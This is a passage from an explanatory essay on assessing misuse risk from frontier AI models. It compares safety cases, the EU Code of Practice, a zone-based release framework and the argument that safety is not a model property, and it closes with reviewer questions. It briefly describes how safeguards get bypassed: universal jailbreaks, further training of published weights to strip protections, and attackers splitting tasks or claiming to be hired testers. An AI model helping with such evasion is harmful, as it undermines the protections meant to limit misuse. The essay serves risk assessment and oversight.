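The developer keeps testing after release, partly by paying outsiders who find jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to pass the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. To check that a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold, because each attempt takes so long. They acknowledge that the method is harder to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when the harm follows within days. The method therefore seems better suited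 to assessing the risk from biological weapons than from the fraud crew's invoice, which might need only one good message.

Resilience enters the calculation as less damage per success or a lower chance of success. Clymer and colleagues leave measuring it to others.

Clymer and colleagues also list six assumptions behind the calculation and admit that some are false, though a developer can choose them so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, which leaves out people who never try because a provider might identify them and people who start because they have heard of a jailbreak. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain numbers, and warn that too much caution would mean "crying wolf". Much of the evidence in the finished safety case is "expert assessment". The calculation's great advantage is that a critic has to say which number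 is wrong, and can then see whether correcting it changes the answer.

### When publication changes several parts at once

The safety case assumes that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights makes that assumption false and can also change the other parts of the safety case.

The hosted model described earlier adds 0.2 successes and $2 million of damage a year. Once its weights are public, the safeguards no longer block any help. Skilled users train the model further and share the result, which raises the uplift from two points to three. But defenders can now run the model on their own machines, which reduces the damage per success from $10 million to $8 million. The open-weight model therefore adds three successes and $24 million of damage a year, 12 times the damage added by the hosted version.

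While the model was hosted, the recovery programme halved the damage from each successful attack to $5 million. Suppose this was partly because the provider noticed attacks and warned the victims. After the model is published, victims no longer get these warnings, and the programme only reduces the damage from $8 million to $6 million.

| Damage the model adds per year | Without the programme | With the programme | Effect of the programme |
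|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | $2 million | $1 million | Halves the damage |
| Published weights | $24 million | $18 million | Cuts it by a quarter |
| Effect of publication | 12 times as much | 18 times as much | |

One assessor correctly finds that the programme halves the damage while the model is hosted. Another correctly finds that publication increases the damage twelvefold in a country without the programme. Multiplying their findings gives $2 million × 12 × ½ = $12 million, but the true figure is $18 million. The parts aren't even separable as ratios here, because each ratio depends on the conditions under which it was measured.

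The size of this error is invented, and the error could be in the opposite direction. If the programme relied on defenders having the model, it might work better after publication. But the links themselves are real. Further training made gpt-oss better at biology, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack after hosted models refused, and Anthropic could detect suspicious biology work only because it ran the service. An assessor should therefore estimate the hosted and published cases separately, rather than adjust one estimate to get the other.

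### The European list of risk sources

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists what developers must consider but mostly lets them choose how to combine it. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though doing so isn't conclusive proof. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

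Developers who sign must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For other possible risks, they have to examine three kinds of source:

- **Capabilities** are what the model can do. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, mentions offensive hacking and the ability to evade human oversight.
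- **Propensities** are what the model tends to do. BCLP's examples include unreliability, lawlessness and discriminatory bias.
- **Affordances** are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, for example through the tools it can use.

A model's propensities matter less for misuse than for accidents, but they still matter. For example, a model that tends to invent facts is less useful to a criminal who can't check its answers.

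The list makes it harder to forget something, but it doesn't show how much each source adds. Developers then have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and the Code lets them express the result as a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of numbers. But a developer could call the risk "moderate" at both 0.2 and two extra successes a year, so the rating might not change even if every safeguard were lost.

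The rule for accepting a risk is stricter. For each of the four compulsory risks, developers must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. They must then decide whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable. If not, they must add protections and start again from identifying the risks.

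Developers must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that didn't bring out the model's best performance, and safeguards that people get round. This is a practical way to deal with parts that affect each other without modelling every link. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", so two developers with the same results could choose very different margins.

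The Code also requires safeguards that suit how the developer releases the model and that can withstand jailbreaks and hostile training. Even if a hosted model and an open-weight model are in the same capability tier, safeguards that are enough for the hosted model may therefore be useless for the open-weight one.

Developers normally have to protect a model against theft, but not if anyone can download a more capable one. This exception is sensible because stealing the model would give a thief less capability than downloading the other one.

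### Weighing exposure against resilience

Tse and colleagues, in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, combine the parts by judgement. They consider four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** covers where and how people use the model, including the laws that apply and any oversight.
- **Threat source** covers who or what might cause harm.
- **Enabling capability** covers what the model can do without additional safeguards. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it.
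- **Societal resilience** covers how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk it creates exceeds that amount. Safeguards are not a separate dimension, which makes sense in a framework for models whose users can remove them.

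Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four dimensions instead of a separate test for each. With separate tests, a model that passes can do more damage than one that fails. Suppose a developer requires an uplift of at most three points, safeguards that block at least 80% of the help, and damage of at most $12 million per success. A hosted model exactly at all three limits passes and, with 100 attempts a year, adds $7.2 million of damage. Another fails because its uplift is four points, but its safeguards block 99% of the help and each success does $5 million of damage. With the same number of attempts, it adds $0.2 million, a thirty-sixth as much.

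That is a good argument against separate pass marks, but it doesn't require a holistic judgement, since multiplication also reveals the problem. Tse and colleagues still want separate measurements. For instance, they want developers to test how far hostile training can raise a model's capabilities and to compare the model with what is already available. But they object to deciding on a release by checking each result against its own limit.

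Their framework then assigns the model to one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk that remains | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including from versions that others might make | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases the model in stages, limits access to approved users, or hosts it while considering publication |
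| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line for some type of harm | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The yellow zone is the most useful part because it changes the question from whether to publish a model to how to release it. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

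The boundaries between the zones are much less clear. "Broadly acceptable" and "tolerable" have no numerical definitions, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones without either making an identifiable mistake. Tse and colleagues also point out that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models, because nobody knows how long the safety training will last. Suppose the yellow zone begins at $5 million of added damage a year, and the estimate for a published model is between $3 million and $30 million. An assessor who reports only the low end would call the model green. The developer should treat it as yellow or worse, because the weights can't be taken back.

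Resilience is also hard to include in a single judgement because it differs between countries. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient "the receiving society" is when the developer releases it. But published weights can reach every country, including those whose hospitals have no security staff. An average across countries would hide those where the harm is likely to be worst, while a limit set for the least prepared country might prevent almost any release. Assessors can at least estimate the harm separately for well-prepared and badly prepared places, so that decision-makers know who would bear it.

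### Whether safety belongs to a model at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

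Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an attacker can keep the incriminating part of a task away from the model, such as the malicious link in a phishing email. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help him would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media had 50 times as much effect on vaccine hesitancy as false ones. In all these cases the model behaves as its developer intended, so making it harder to jailbreak would not help.

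Engineers in other fields already work this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on frontier AI typically considers dangers apart from any specific application.

Narayanan and Kapoor do allow exceptions. They say a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever the user does with them. They originally gave sexual images made without consent as an example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured agreed.

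The objection most weakens the claim that refusal training makes a model safe. It weakens measurements of capability less, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more of those. They propose that testers find out what attackers can newly do with the best models, so that defenders get an early warning, rather than ask whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They also want assessors to estimate marginal risk for each type of misuse. Some safeguards also withstand the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor think monitoring is much easier than refusing the right requests, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the attack that followed.

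Part of the argument has also become weaker since March 2024. It works best for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. An AI agent that carries out a whole attack on a company network has access to the targets, the stolen passwords and the data being copied out, so its operator can't hide much of the context. The operator can still divide the work among several agents or claim that the company hired him to test its defences.

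*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind altogether. Data filtering supports this view because it gives the model a protection that is hard to remove. But an assessor still can't call a model safe from its test results alone, because the two points of uplift in the first example depend on who the attackers are and what they can do without help, as well as on the model.

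### The case for keeping the parts separate

If safety depends on many factors together, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor, who take this view of safety, concede that it makes responsibility "extremely messy". They think the idea of a safe model has lasted partly because it would make accountability fairly clear. A company would be liable only if its model's safety guarantees failed.

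Assessing the parts separately makes it somewhat easier to assign responsibility. The developer is responsible for its capability tests and filters, the company that hosts a model for monitoring it, and the hospital for its backups. After an attack, investigators can check which of them fell short of what the assessment assumed. If the assessment contained only an overall verdict of "tolerable", the developer could blame the hospital and the hospital could blame the model. But separate responsibilities still leave gaps between the parts. In the recovery programme example, the provider's warnings stopped when the developer published the weights, and the teams studying the weights and running the programme might not have noticed.

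Separate claims are also easier to test. AISI and its American counterpart reported that Kimi K3 had turned none of 41 known flaws into a complete exploit, and another laboratory can check this by running the same test. Nobody can rerun a holistic judgement in that way. If a second panel disagreed with the first, the disagreement wouldn't show which panel had made a mistake or what the mistake was.

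The most practical reason to judge capabilities separately from societal resilience is that a fixed capability threshold lets a developer prepare safeguards before a model reaches it. The European Commission's Code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. If the threshold also moved with society's resilience, the developer would have to forecast how quickly hospitals in dozens of countries will install fixes. A fixed threshold can become wrong as society becomes better or worse prepared, but the developer can revise it every year or so and know in the meantime what it has to do.

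These are good reasons to measure and report the parts separately, but they don't justify releasing a model just because each part has passed its own test.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can find many of the problems in an assessment without repeating the tests, by asking these questions:

1. **Does each result name the access and safeguards it assumes?** "No uplift for attackers" may be true of a public version with its filters on and false of the same weights without them. The Code asks developers to describe each version they release and how its safeguards and risks differ from the others'.

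2. **Does the assessment give the risk both with the safeguards working and with the model at full capability?** The Code requires this comparison too. In the first example it would show $2 million and $20 million a year, so the reviewer would know that $18 million depends on the safeguards.

3. **Do all the numbers describe the same attacker?** Multiplying the uplift for novices by the success rate of professional jailbreakers describes a person who may not exist. Clymer and colleagues deliberately use testers who are better than the novices in their threat model, so their error exaggerates the risk. Testing the safeguards with amateurs when the real threat is a professional group would hide it.

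4. **Has the assessor counted any protection twice, or relied on one that the release removes?** A filter on the training data may already have lowered the capability score. A recovery plan may depend on warnings from a provider that won't exist once the weights are public.

5. **What is the baseline, and does it include earlier releases?** A small increase over last month's model can hide a large one over several years.

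6. **Which number would reverse the decision if it were wrong?** If the limit in the first example were $5 million a year, the model would reach it once the safeguards let through 25% of the help instead of 10%. The reviewer should ask how confident the testers are that the true figure is below 25%.

7. **What would make the assessment out of date, and could the developer still act?** The Code requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A developer that hosts its model can respond within a month, as in the safety case, but it can't withdraw published weights at all.

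8. **Who ran the tests, and what did they stand to gain?** Clymer and colleagues want testers who earn more by breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer outside testers because a developer that builds a powerful attack with its own model, and can't prevent others from doing the same, then has to admit what it is releasing.

9. **Can anyone outside the company check the results?** Under the Code, developers give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They also generally give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that the evaluators can measure what the public version's filters might be hiding.
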